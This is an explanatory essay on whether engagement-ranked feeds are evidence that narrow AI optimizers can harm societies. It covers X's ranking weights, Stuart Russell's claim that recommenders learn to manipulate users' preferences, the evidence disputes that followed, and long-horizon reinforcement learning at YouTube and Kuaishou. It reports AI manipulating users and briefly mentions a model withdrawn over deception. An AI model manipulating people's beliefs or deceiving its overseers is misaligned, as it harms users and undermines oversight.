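# Recommender systems as evidence that narrow optimizers can cause society-wide harm

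## How recommender systems work and how their effects are measured

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items (posts, videos, products) for each user from a pool too large to browse. Social media feeds, video sites and online shops all use them. Most feeds rank items by predicted engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, watch time and return visits. Writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, often cite these feeds as a case in which a system of limited abilities has already changed a whole society. Judging that claim requires knowing what a feed computes and how its effects on users can be measured.

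Recommender systems predate social media. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) traces them to the late 1990s, when the usual method was to find customers with similar histories and offer each what the others had liked. The Netflix Prize, a contest that ran from 2006 to 2009 to predict how people would rate films, turned the field towards prediction. A typical entry used past ratings to learn a list of numbers, usually 20 to 100, for each user u and each item i. It scored the pair by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the products: s(u,i) = p_u · q_i, where p_u is the user's list and q_i the item's. If one of the numbers happens to track romance, a user who is high on it gets a high score for *Titanic*. Because ratings are scarce, most platforms now learn from what users do, which is plentiful and free to collect, and so feeds came to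 predict engagement.

### How a feed ranks posts

X, formerly Twitter, is the best-documented current example. It first published ranking code in 2023, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, call it the first very large platform to do so in such detail. In May, X (2026) released documentation describing what happens when a user opens the "For You" feed.

The server first gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows, and others are from accounts the user doesn't follow. To find the second kind, a model turns the user's history into a list of numbers and each post into another, then picks the posts whose lists have the highest dot product with the user's, much as the Netflix entries did. Bekavac and Mayer put the pool at about 1,700 posts in the 2025 version of the code. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already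 seen and posts from blocked or muted accounts.

Next comes prediction. A second model reads the user's record of likes, replies and shares and estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that this user will take each of several actions. The May documentation lists fifteen, among them liking, replying, reposting, watching the video, muting the author and reporting the post. The model looks at each candidate separately, so a post's score does not depend on which other posts happen to be in the batch. A simple formula then combines the predictions:

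score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The model learns the probabilities from data, but people at the company choose the weights. They give positive weights to actions the company wants more of and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports.

According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned walkthrough of the code, some scores are reduced after the sum. The second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and posts from strangers keep 75%. The server selects the top 50 posts, runs a final check for spam, violence and similar content, and shows about 35, with advertisements in between.

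As the user scrolls, the server logs what they do with each post, and these logs become training data for later versions of the model. De Pasquale and colleagues describe this as a closed loop, in which the system determines what people see and their reactions train the system. The logs therefore contain no reactions to posts that the system never showed, so a missing like may mean that the user was not interested or that the post never came up.

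### What the weights do

This example uses three invented posts and three actions: liking, replying and hiding. A like has weight 1 and a hide has weight −5. The table gives each post's score with a reply weight of 1 and with a reply weight of 10.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(hide) | Score, reply weight 1 | Score, reply weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's baby photograph | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.325 | 0.595 |
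| A guide to mending a bicycle | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.150 | 0.240 |
| An insult aimed at one party's voters | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.130 | 1.030 |

The insult ranks last with the lower reply weight (0.08 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.13) and first with the higher one (0.08 + 1.00 − 0.05 = 1.03), although the predictions and the user's tastes are the same in both cases. It ranks first once a reply counts for more than about 3.8 likes. *Recommender Systems II* (2022), a set of lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University, makes the same point in its simplest form with a shop that earns r when a recommendation succeeds, which happens with probability p. The shop will prefer item j to a more likely item k whenever r_j/r_k is greater than p_k/p_j, so an item half as likely to sell still ranks first if it earns more than twice as much.

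The real weights have varied a good deal. Bekavac and Mayer recount that in the 2023 release a reply weighed as much as 27 likes, or 150 if the post's author then engaged with it. The 2025 update was in some ways less informative. The two auditors found 13 points where the running code relied on a model, list or setting that the public could not see, and the parts that decide ranking were among the hardest to inspect. X then added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported for a Russian security news site in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists the weights as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a post's link and −234 for a report.

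These weights multiply probabilities for a single viewer and have nothing to do with how many likes a post already has. Many people misread them and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are also very rare. If a viewer has one chance in 10,000 of reporting a post, the penalty is 0.0234, and a 5% chance of a like adds 0.025, which is enough to offset it. The tenfold weight on replies also has to be considered together with how often people reply. In the table, the baby photograph draws one reply for every ten likes, so at a reply weight of 10 the two actions add the same amount to its score.

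The weights also change. *X AI Algorithm Update*, a reading of the code by one user, Mick, as it stood in early December 2026, lists a weight of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". That penalty had grown in several steps from −43.2 in August, and a predicted "not interested" now offsets about 79 predicted likes. In the invented example, with a reply weight of 10, a hide penalty worth about 53 likes would be enough to return the baby photograph to the top. The reply weight alone therefore does not show that a feed favours quarrels. The ranking also depends on the penalties and on the predicted probabilities, which are not public for real users. X has also written a rule that ignores predicted replies for posts that solicit them, although Mick could not confirm that it was live.

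Conclusions drawn from X's published code may not generalize. Bekavac and Mayer note that outsiders cannot verify that a company runs the code it publishes. However, the basic design is not unique to X. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes the code first released in 2023 as an ordinary engagement predictor of a type common to most large platforms.

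### In what sense the system is narrow

A narrow optimizer is a system that searches for whatever raises one measured target in one domain, with no general abilities. X's ranker fits this description well. Its target is the weighted sum, its domain is the order of posts in a feed, and all it can do is score posts that people have already written. The formula doesn't include a user's opinions or state of mind. Recommender systems also usually target only the immediate response to the item on the screen. De Pasquale and colleagues describe reinforcement learning methods, which can take later responses into account, as still largely experimental.

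A narrow system can be large and modern. X's ranker is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted its code from Grok-1, a language model. The ranker is narrow because of its training and its output, which is a list of probabilities that a user will take particular actions. The boundary between recommender systems and general models has become less clear, however. Bekavac and Mayer found that since 2025 the Grok language model has labelled and moderated posts before they reach the ranker, and they quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that his company is working on merging language models with its recommendation systems. A feed of this kind still optimizes for engagement, but it uses a general model to describe the posts it ranks. Most published field experiments tested the older kind of feed.

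### Measuring an effect

Heavy users of a feed differ from light users in many ways besides how much they use it. A person who is already angry about politics will seek out political posts, and the ranker will then supply more of them, so anger and exposure are correlated whichever came first. Comparing people who choose different settings does not help much. European law requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a feed without profiling, but the people who switch it on probably differ from those who don't.

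Random assignment avoids this problem. Researchers recruit users and randomly assign each to one of two feeds. The two groups are then alike on average in everything else, including traits nobody thought to measure, so any later difference too large to be due to chance can be attributed to the feed.

Reports on social media research often confuse random selection with random assignment. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein and colleagues randomly selected 715 X users, asked about their values, and compared the posts in each person's "Following" and "For You" feeds. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to appear in "For You". This is evidence about what the ranking promotes, but the study doesn't estimate how reading those posts affects people, because the researchers did not assign feeds to users.

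Studies of political effects most often measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other one. Surveys measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which respondents rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), with 50 as neutral. Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other 25 has a gap of 50. The gap measures only feelings, so it can grow even if a person's views on issues such as taxes stay the same.

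Studies use different scales, so researchers usually divide an effect by the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of the measure across people:

effect in SD = (average with the treatment − average without it) / SD

Suppose the average gap is 48 points among people with an altered feed and 50 among the rest, with a standard deviation (SD) of 25. The effect is −2/25, or −0.08 SD. An effect of 0.1 SD would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile, a shift that is hardly noticeable in one person. A small average can also hide larger changes in a few people, because an average of 0.05 SD could mean that everyone moved very slightly, or that one person in twenty moved by a full SD and the others not at all.

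Detecting small effects requires large experiments. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs about 15.7/d² people, where d is the effect in SD. That is roughly 400 per group for an effect of 0.2 SD, 1,600 for 0.1 and 6,300 for 0.05. If a study of 500 people finds no significant effect, it has therefore ruled out a large effect but little else. Effects are even harder to detect when people ignore their assignment. If a fifth of the treated group go back to the old feed, a true effect of 0.10 SD will show up as 0.08.

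### Three comparisons

Experiments on social media answer different questions according to what they compare, and much confusion comes from treating the answers as interchangeable.

Some studies compare using a platform with not using it. Researchers pay a random half of their volunteers to deactivate an account for a few weeks. The measured effect includes that of everything on the platform, such as messages from friends, notifications, advertisements and news, as well as whatever people do with the time they get back. If deactivation makes people happier or less hostile, the ranking may be responsible, but leaving a site with no ranking might have had the same effect.

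Other studies compare an algorithmic feed, ordered by predicted engagement, with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Everyone stays on the platform, so this comparison tests the recommender, but it tests several parts of it together. On X, switching to the chronological feed changes the order of posts and removes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. People may also spend less time on the chronological feed if they find it duller. The chronological feed favours accounts that post most often, and earlier suggestions of whom to follow may have influenced which accounts appear in it, so it is not a neutral baseline.

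The remaining design compares the default ranking with one that researchers have altered in a single way, for instance by lowering a weight or pushing a certain type of post down the page. This design most directly tests whether the optimization target causes the harm. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) applies it in a simulation with 50,000 artificial users, in which only the scoring rule varies. The simulation gives full control over the experiment, but artificial users may not behave like real people. Researchers once needed a company's help to run such tests on live platforms, but a browser extension can now reorder the page on the user's own computer. The Stanford team has built one that ranks posts by the values a user states.

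Only the chronological-feed and altered-ranking experiments test the recommender. Even these usually change the feeds of only a few thousand people, while everyone else, including the people who write the posts, keeps the old ranking.

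## The argument and the people who make it

People who cite feeds as an early case of harm from AI rely on five premises, the fifth being the lesson they draw from the other four:

1. Recommenders are narrow optimizers, yet they outdo people at winning attention.
2. Their target, engagement, is not what users or society value.
3. Pursuing that target changes how people behave and what they believe.
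4. These changes are harmful, and they extend across whole societies.
5. Keeping a system narrow therefore does not make it safe.

Proponents rarely set the argument out at this length. They usually go straight from what a feed optimizes to the state of democracy in a paragraph or two, and the first steps are plausible enough that a reader may not notice the assumptions behind the later ones. The last step is logically sound, because "narrow systems are safe" is a general claim, which one harmful narrow system refutes. But the harm has to be real, and the optimizer has to have caused it. If people quarrel online mainly because the internet lets strangers reach one another, the case is not evidence about narrow AI.

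### Two readings of the third premise

The third premise is ambiguous. In its weak form, the system shows people whatever they will click on, and seeing it day after day changes them as a side effect. In its strong form, the system changes users because changed users engage more. Both forms involve an induced preference shift, which is a change in what a user wants caused by what the recommender showed them.

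An invented example shows the difference between a myopic system, which maximizes the response to the next item, and a long-horizon system, which maximizes the total over many future steps. Suppose a feed will show one user 1,000 posts of two kinds, A and B. The user clicks on 10% of A posts and 8% of B posts, but seeing 200 B posts would turn the user into an enthusiast who clicks on 12% of them from then on. The myopic system shows A every time and gets 100 clicks. The long-horizon system shows B every time and gets 112 clicks, 16 from the first 200 posts and 96 from the other 800.

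Only the long-horizon system fits the strong form, though the myopic one may change its user just as much. If the A posts are insults aimed at a political party, a thousand of them could well affect the user, but the myopic system did not select them for that effect.

The fifth premise needs only the weak form, since a harmful side effect is still harm. The difference between the two forms matters more for predicting what more capable recommenders will do. If the weak form is right, they will be better at finding what people already want to click on, whereas if the strong form is right, they will be better at changing people, which is much more alarming.

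### Russell on predictable users

The best-known version of the argument comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he used social media feeds to give readers an inkling of the danger from more capable machines. He writes that the feeds' algorithms aren't particularly intelligent but directly influence billions of people. Their designers typically have them maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. Russell argues that the way to do this is to change the user's preferences, rather than simply present things the user likes, because a user with more predictable preferences is easier to supply with items that he or she will click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. He allows that there may be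 articles that committed centrists reliably click on, but finds it hard to imagine what they would be.

Russell states the strong form of the argument as fact. He writes that the algorithm, like any rational entity, learns to modify its environment, in this case the user's mind, to maximize its reward. He lists consequences that include a revival of fascism, the collapse of the social contract on which democracies rest, and possibly the break-up of NATO and the European Union. He attributes these to "a few lines of code," while granting that some humans helped.

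Even if optimizing for clicks leads feeds to make people more predictable, it takes a further argument to show that feeds make people more extreme. A user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but worth nothing to the platform. The platform benefits when a user is very likely to click on something the feed can supply, which need not be political. A person who opens every video about trout fishing is as valuable to the platform as any partisan.

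In *Human Compatible*, Russell uses the example to make a point about objectives. He then criticizes the usual definition of machine intelligence, which says a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. Such a machine does harm when people give it the wrong objective, and he thinks greater intelligence makes matters worse. He states the fifth premise most clearly in a newspaper interview, *‘Yeah, we’re spooked’* (Davis, 2021), which reports his concern that a machine could be seriously dangerous without outdoing people at everything. Russell said that this was "unfolding now" and gave social media as the example.

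Russell took the argument to a larger audience in the BBC's Reith Lectures. He was the first computer scientist the BBC had chosen to give them, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell* (2021). Computing's *Social media* reports that in the lectures he repeated the sentence about modifying the user's mind and claimed that the algorithms had surpassed every dictator in history at changing people's "cognitive intake". That intake is what people read and watch, and a feed controls much of it. But the comparison with dictators doesn't show how far the intake changes anyone's beliefs.

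Russell also told the Reith audience that these algorithms "don't even know that humans exist or have minds". This is consistent with the claim that they manipulate people, because a system that learns by trial and error can find that one sequence of posts leads to more clicks than another without any representation of why. But the strong form of the argument requires a learning method that gives a post credit for clicks that come much later. Whether real recommenders use such a method is a question for work on models of preference change.

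Russell does not accuse engineers of planning this. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of another interview with him describes hundreds of small nudges a day that gradually alter people's beliefs. On this account, the effect is a by-product of the design, and companies are under pressure not to change an algorithm that earns them a lot of money.

His written testimony to a US Senate hearing in July 2023 is more cautious. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) keeps the mechanism but attributes it to "theoretical analysis and simulations", which he says suggest that recommenders learn to manipulate users through a long process of behaviour change that makes users more predictable. He now appeals to common sense to link predictability with extreme views, and describes greater polarization as something "one would expect to see". The passage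 does not mention fascism or NATO. He also writes that nobody can run large-scale experiments to test the hypothesis, because the companies are secretive and have failed to work with researchers in good faith. His complaint about access was fair, but in making it he also conceded that he had no such test to cite. Browser extensions that reorder a live feed have since removed part of the obstacle.

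Russell still makes the general argument about objectives. In October 2026, after OpenAI had scrapped its GPT-6.1 Astra model over signs of deception, The Information interviewed him for *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he compared giving a powerful system a fixed goal to the wish of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and lost his food and family as a result. InternetUA's account does not mention recommender systems, so it does not show whether he still makes his claim about them.

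### Human weaknesses and misaligned feeds

Tristan Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns for changes in how technology companies design their products. Its version of the argument depends on the first premise. The center says that conversations about the future focus on the point where technology surpasses human capability and overlook "a much earlier point where technology exceeds human vulnerabilities". A machine can reach that earlier point by finding one thing people do badly, such as stopping an activity, without matching them at science, planning and everything else they do well.

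A narrow system can overpower people in one respect by exploiting a weakness. But the same explanation applies to slot machines, which have no intelligence and still keep some players longer than they meant to stay. If exploiting a weakness is enough, the danger is much older than AI, and the argument needs an account of what an optimizer adds. The most likely answer is search and scale, because a feed can try millions of posts on billions of people and record what worked on each.

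Harris continues to use social media as a precedent for AI, as he did in April 2026 on Sam Harris's podcast *Making Sense*. According to Shortform's summary of the episode, *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*, he argued that the United States developed social media first and turned it into a tool of mass manipulation that harmed its own society. He was warning that a country can build AI before its rivals and still be harmed by it. That warning is about racing to build AI, and it would apply to general systems as much as to narrow ones.

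*Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, a 2019 post by Vendrov and Nixon, opens with the center's line about vulnerabilities. It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good, and argues that improving recommenders is among the best problems such people could work on. Vendrov and Nixon put most weight on the second premise. They write that feeds optimize what is easy to measure, such as clicks and time spent, and that these metrics are only weakly correlated with what users care about. An aligned recommender would give more weight to what people would want with more information and time to think. It might let users describe a long-term goal, such as getting fit, and adjust its suggestions to fit that goal.

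They describe the optimizer as thousands of engineers, the latest machine learning and a significant fraction of the world's computing power, all working to raise the same metrics, whereas Russell writes of a few lines of code. Their description makes it easier to believe that feeds outdo people at winning attention, but it also makes the system less obviously narrow, because human beings with general intelligence do much of the searching.

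Vendrov and Nixon also tried to quantify the harm. They estimated that people spend 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million person-years every year. (The three figures they list add up to 2.14 billion, but they wanted only the order of magnitude.) They reasoned that if an aligned recommender made that time 1% better, the gain would be a million quality-adjusted life years (years of life in full health) annually, but the 1% is an assumption. They said that the true harm could easily be a hundred times larger or smaller, and Vendrov noted that he had very low confidence that the numbers meant anything.

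They think the larger benefit would be to the alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match human abilities in every area. Aligning recommenders and aligning AGI both involve learning what people want from limited feedback and withstanding deliberate attempts to game the system, and researchers can test solutions on real users of recommenders. This argument would hold even if recommenders had done little damage so far.

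An engineer on Netflix's recommender replied that he did not know what it would mean for his system to be aligned, or how to measure it. He added that people surely prefer its suggestions to random ones, and that Netflix earns money from subscriptions, not viewing time. Another reader answered that random suggestions might suit him better, since YouTube's kept him on the site for longer than he wanted. Proponents of the second premise have to say what users value before they can show that engagement falls short of it.

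### The dispute over evidence

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from people who worry about AI themselves. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (April 2021), Zach Freitas-Groff quoted Russell's passage and asked whether anyone could support it. He did not doubt that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users, but the claim that this was already happening surprised him. He reasoned that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from it would be indistinguishable from noise and small compared with the gain from showing people what they already want to click on. In the invented example, he would doubt that many posts like B exist.

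He also distinguished preferences from information. A feed that introduces someone to a new YouTube channel may earn many later clicks because the person has learned where to find what they already wanted. A change in what people click on is therefore not enough to show that their preferences have changed. Ozzie Gooen replied on the forum that the distinction is slight, since it is hard to say whether people who disagree about abortion differ in their preferences or their information. Gooen added that partisan news channels seem to change their viewers, so a recommender that steers people towards those channels would also change them.

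In the same discussion, which Freitas-Groff began under the name zdgroff, a commenter called reallyeli asked why anyone should prefer Russell's explanation to a simpler one, in which people click on extreme political content, an algorithm that maximizes clicks supplies it, and they become more extreme as a result. This is the weak form, and Freitas-Groff agreed that it was the more natural reading. To tell the two explanations apart, reallyeli suggested imagining that extreme content did not make anyone more predictable. Training would probably not produce a feed with less of it, since such content wins clicks immediately. A real test would have the algorithm choose between a post with a high chance of a click and a post that is less likely to be clicked but polarizes those who click it, much like A and B above. Reallyeli was not sure that posts of the second kind exist naturally.

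Sam Clarke defended Russell against commenters who had asked whether the algorithm radicalizes people "intentionally", replying that this was beside the point. Training keeps whichever model scores best, so if changing users is a good way to score, it will favour a model that changes them, whatever one says about its goals. That seems right, but it leaves open whether changing users is a good way to score. An experiment showing that feeds polarize people would not by itself support the strong form, because the simpler explanation predicts the same result.

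Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a newsletter on the field, went further. In 2021 he reviewed the most widely read arguments for worrying about recommenders and found them unconvincing. One was an interview in which Harris faced the objection that WhatsApp also has bad outcomes, despite having no recommender or advertisements. By Shah's account, Harris agreed that WhatsApp was terrible and spoke of lynchings as though they supported his case. If anything they weaken it, since ranking cannot cause harm on a service that doesn't use it. Shah found a different explanation more persuasive: people now see the other side's worst behaviour picked from hundreds of millions of people rather than thousands, and their intuitions have not adjusted.

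Shah objected to Vendrov and Nixon's claim that feeds were extremely addictive and had side effects including damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalization. He checked the four links supporting it. Two led to news articles, which he disregarded on principle. The third led to a study of what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, and he could see no connection with harm to relationships. The fourth led to a paper on phones and cognitive capacity, and he asked why the effect should be blamed on recommenders when it could just as easily be due to email. His rule about news articles is too strict, but his objections to the two studies do not depend on it.

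One of the pair replied that Shah was right, and on 18 October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a correction to the post. They wrote that the evidence for concrete harms directly attributable to recommenders is "quite weak and speculative", but that their main argument does not strongly depend on it. This is true of the argument about AGI, which needs only a set of shared technical problems, but less so of the figure of a million life years, which depends on feeds harming their users.

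Shah was not satisfied with the remaining arguments. He argued that anyone who wants to help with AGI should probably work on it directly, particularly because he thought recommenders were too unlike the planning systems that alignment research is about. Without a known problem to fix, it is also hard to tell whether a given change would do good or harm. Even a seemingly helpful change, such as a feed that takes requests in plain language, might increase polarization if people used it to look up how terrible their opponents are.

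Shah said he was not convinced that feeds are harmless either. When a reader objected that companies have an obvious incentive to spend billions on systems that hold people's attention, he answered that this justified raising the hypothesis but was a poor reason to believe it. He would trust even mediocre data over a plausible theory on a question about technology that billions of very different people use.

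## In what sense a feed algorithm is a superhuman optimizer

The first premise is that recommenders are narrow optimizers and better than people at winning attention. On a real platform, "optimizer" could refer to the trained model, the process that trains it, the company that tests new versions, or the creators who make the posts and videos. These search in different ways, and not all are narrow.

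### What does the optimizing

By itself, X's ranking model only predicts how users will respond to posts. If it gives each of a hundred posts an 8% chance of a like, its predictions are good when about eight of them get one, and correctly predicting that a user won't like a post counts as much as correctly predicting that they will. The system optimizes for engagement only when the server sorts posts by the weighted sum of these predictions, and then only over the posts available at that moment.

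Training is a search too. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors on logged behaviour. The log is complete before training starts, so a model gains nothing at this stage by making users easier to predict next month. Ordinary training looks for accuracy.

The company, however, is looking for engagement. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe ranking at YouTube as two nested problems:

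θ*(Φ) = the θ that minimizes prediction loss(data; θ, Φ)

Φ* = the Φ that maximizes M(θ*(Φ)), within a limit on cost

Here θ stands for the numbers the model learns. Φ stands for what engineers decide beforehand, such as the model's structure, the training method and the reward it learns to predict. M stands for the business metrics, which the company can measure only by putting the trained model in front of users. It does this with an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version while others keep the old one. The company launches the new version if its metrics are better.

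Suppose two versions of a model forecast clicks equally well, but people who get the second open the app slightly more often by the third week. The company launches the second. Neither model computed anything about the third week, and the engineers may not know why one did better. A model that only predicts can therefore be part of a larger process that selects for engagement. That process can even favour a version that changes users' habits, as long as the change shows up before the test ends. *PIT* (2026) describes a 24-day test at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. It gives priority to time spent in the app and a seven-day measure of retention, so the company selects for more than the next click.

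This outer search is slow because each test yields only a few noisy numbers and can only compare versions that someone has proposed. The gains are also small. Wang and colleagues list seven changes to one of YouTube's main surfaces (a page or section of the app). None raised that surface's metric by more than 0.21% or the metric for YouTube as a whole by more than 0.06%. A change to another surface raised that surface's metric by 1.10% and the YouTube-wide metric by 0.08%.

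Small improvements to a recommender add up. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix subscribers in early 2025. For 60 days, one group kept a frozen version of the recommender while the other received every improvement Netflix released, each of which had already passed its own test. Together, the improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of days on which people played something by 0.21%.

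Language models now do part of this work. At YouTube, agents built on Google's Gemini models propose changes, write the code, train the candidates and manage the live tests. Wang and colleagues report that the agents run around 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten for human engineers. The engineers now supply the initial idea and review the results. One agent rewrote the reward itself, adding a signal of whether the user is actively engaging with the site. *AutoLR* (2026) describes a more cautious arrangement, in which agents do everything up to packaging a new version, but engineers decide whether it enters a live test and whether all users get it.

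A ranker can only choose among existing posts, so creators do the rest of the search by making new ones and seeing which reach an audience. De Pasquale and colleagues describe creators shifting towards formats they know win engagement, such as sensational or emotionally charged ones. Creators would adapt somewhat to any rule for distributing attention. A chronological feed, for example, gives people a reason to post more often.

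The ranker is therefore a narrow optimizer, but the platform as a whole is not. If a feed does harm, some of the optimization behind it may have come from engineers, language models and creators, all of which have general abilities.

### Myopic and long-horizon objectives

How far ahead a recommender optimizes depends on how its objective counts later responses. Let r_t be the reward at step t, such as a click or a minute of viewing. A long-horizon system maximizes the expected value of the discounted sum

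R = r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + … = Σ γ^t r_t

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts and the system is myopic. If γ is 0.9, a click ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 of a click now.

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for maximizing such a sum by trial and error. Many of these methods learn a function Q(s, a), the expected discounted total after taking action a in state s. In a recommender, the state is what the system has recorded about the user, and the action is what it shows them. A myopic ranker estimates only the first term of the sum.

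The value of γ matters as much as the method. In the earlier example, 200 posts of kind B turned a user into an enthusiast, and the long-horizon system counted all 1,000 posts equally. With discounting, it would choose B only if γ were above about 0.997 per post. At 0.9, a click 200 posts away counts for less than a billionth of a click now, so the system would always show A, as the myopic one does.

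How far ahead the system looks also depends on what counts as a step. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) sets γ to 0.9 for each song in a listening session, so the system looks ahead roughly ten songs. If each step were a visit, the same γ would make it look ahead roughly ten visits.

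### Reinforcement learning on live platforms

Several of the largest platforms have used reinforcement learning for years, although De Pasquale and colleagues call it largely experimental in this field. Companies have good reasons to avoid it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the methods as brittle and inefficient in their use of data.

Facebook applied reinforcement learning to push notifications. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) reports that the company had previously filtered them with a weighted sum of predictions, much like X's ranking formula, and that this method missed effects that appeared long after a notification was sent. The new system learned Q values, which estimate long-term reward, for sending and for dropping each notification, and sent it when the difference was large enough. The reward counted later activity on Facebook,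 minus a penalty for each notification sent. In a live test, the new system initially performed about as well as the old one, then outperformed it as it retrained daily on its own results. *Horizon* does not compare it with a version that considered only immediate reward, so the test does not show how much of the gain came from accounting for long-term effects.

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a three-week test on YouTube of a new ranker with the same network structure and inputs as the one in production. The new ranker estimated a video's long-term effect on engagement, across a user's visits over multiple days, while the production ranker estimated only the immediate effect. Users who got the new ranker had more engagement time per session.

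*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that YouTube later launched a long-horizon ranker on its watch page, then on its home page and Shorts feed. For each video, the ranker estimates how much more satisfaction, as YouTube measures it, will follow if the user clicks on the video than if the user leaves the page. Leaving can have value too, because the user may come back through the home page or a search. When the team set that value to zero, the watch page's contribution to the main metric rose by 0.2%, but the metric for YouTube as a whole fell by 0.46%.

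Kuaishou has the most explicit long-horizon objective. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo et al., 2023) describes a system trained to minimize the discounted sum of the gaps between a user's visits, so that people would come back sooner. The discount factor, γ, is 0.95 per visit, which gives a visit 20 ahead about a third of the weight of the next one. The system chooses videos indirectly, by setting the weights on eight predictions, including watch time, likes and comments. At X, people set weights of this kind. In a simulator built from Kuaishou's logs, users returned after 1.96 days on average under a basic version with γ at 0.9, compared with 2.00 days with γ at 0. Taking into account visits beyond the next one therefore shortened the average gap by 2%.

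Kuaishou has since moved to generative recommenders, which produce codes for the next videos much as a language model produces words. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a test on its two main feeds, which have 400 million daily users. The generator alone hardly changed the time people spent in the app (+0.01% and +0.06%). Nearly all the gain came from adding a reward model, a second network that scores the generated videos. Matveev and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning in such systems aligns the generator with the reward model and does not optimize long-term reward, so its use does not prove that a system optimizes over a long horizon.

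| System | What it maximizes | Gain in live tests |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook notifications (Gauci and colleagues) | Discounted activity after sending or dropping an alert | "Significant", no figure given |
| YouTube home page (*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*) | Engagement over several days of visits | Longer engagement per session, size shown only in a chart |
| YouTube ranking (Wu and colleagues) | Discounted satisfaction across YouTube | +0.21% in the main metric at launch, +0.66% from a later refinement |
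| Kuaishou retention (Cai and colleagues) | Shorter discounted time between visits | +0.45% app openings, +0.2% daily users |
| Kuaishou generative feed (*OneRec Technical Report*) | Score from a reward model | +0.54% and +1.24% time in the app |

Later generative systems have brought gains of similar size. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) shows increases of 0.47% and 0.74% in time spent on Kuaishou's two apps. It also finds that training on real user feedback tends to raise time in the app, while training on a reward model tends to raise likes and other interactions. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports that a new version raised usage time by 0.37% on Kwai Brazil, where generated candidates supply 57% of what users see. A generative system for Kuaishou's notifications raised daily users by 0.126%, according to *HGenPush* (2026).

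*Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) concludes that higher scores from a reward model, which stands in for users, do not necessarily bring more engagement. It reports a two-week live test that produced no significant change in clicks or time spent.

Some of these systems meet one condition of Russell's strong claim because they credit a recommendation for what users do much later. But users may come back sooner because the videos suit them better, because they have formed a habit, or because their tastes have changed, and a retention metric does not distinguish these causes. Researchers have used simulations to explore whether such a system would manipulate its users.

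### What "superhuman" means

Gains of a few tenths of a percent are valuable to companies with very large audiences, though they look modest for a superhuman optimizer. *KuaiFormer* (2024) treats a 0.1% rise in watch time as a satisfactory result on a platform with 400 million daily users. Each gain is also measured against a system that engineers had already tuned, so measuring the total effect of ranking requires a comparison with something much simpler.

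*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates how engagement on Netflix would change under other recommenders. It uses a statistical model of viewing choices, fitted to data on two million American users and about 7,000 titles. Random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16%, recommending the most popular titles to everyone by 12%, and returning to matrix factorization, the method of the Netflix Prize era, by 4%. These are estimates rather than live results, but the model's predictions of how viewers switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of a randomized experiment.

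A list of popular titles, the same for every user, would therefore keep 88% of the engagement. The share of a platform's traffic that comes from recommendations greatly overstates how much use the ranking causes. Aridor and colleagues put that share at about 80% of viewing for Netflix, but it measures where people found what they watched, and most of them would have watched something anyway.

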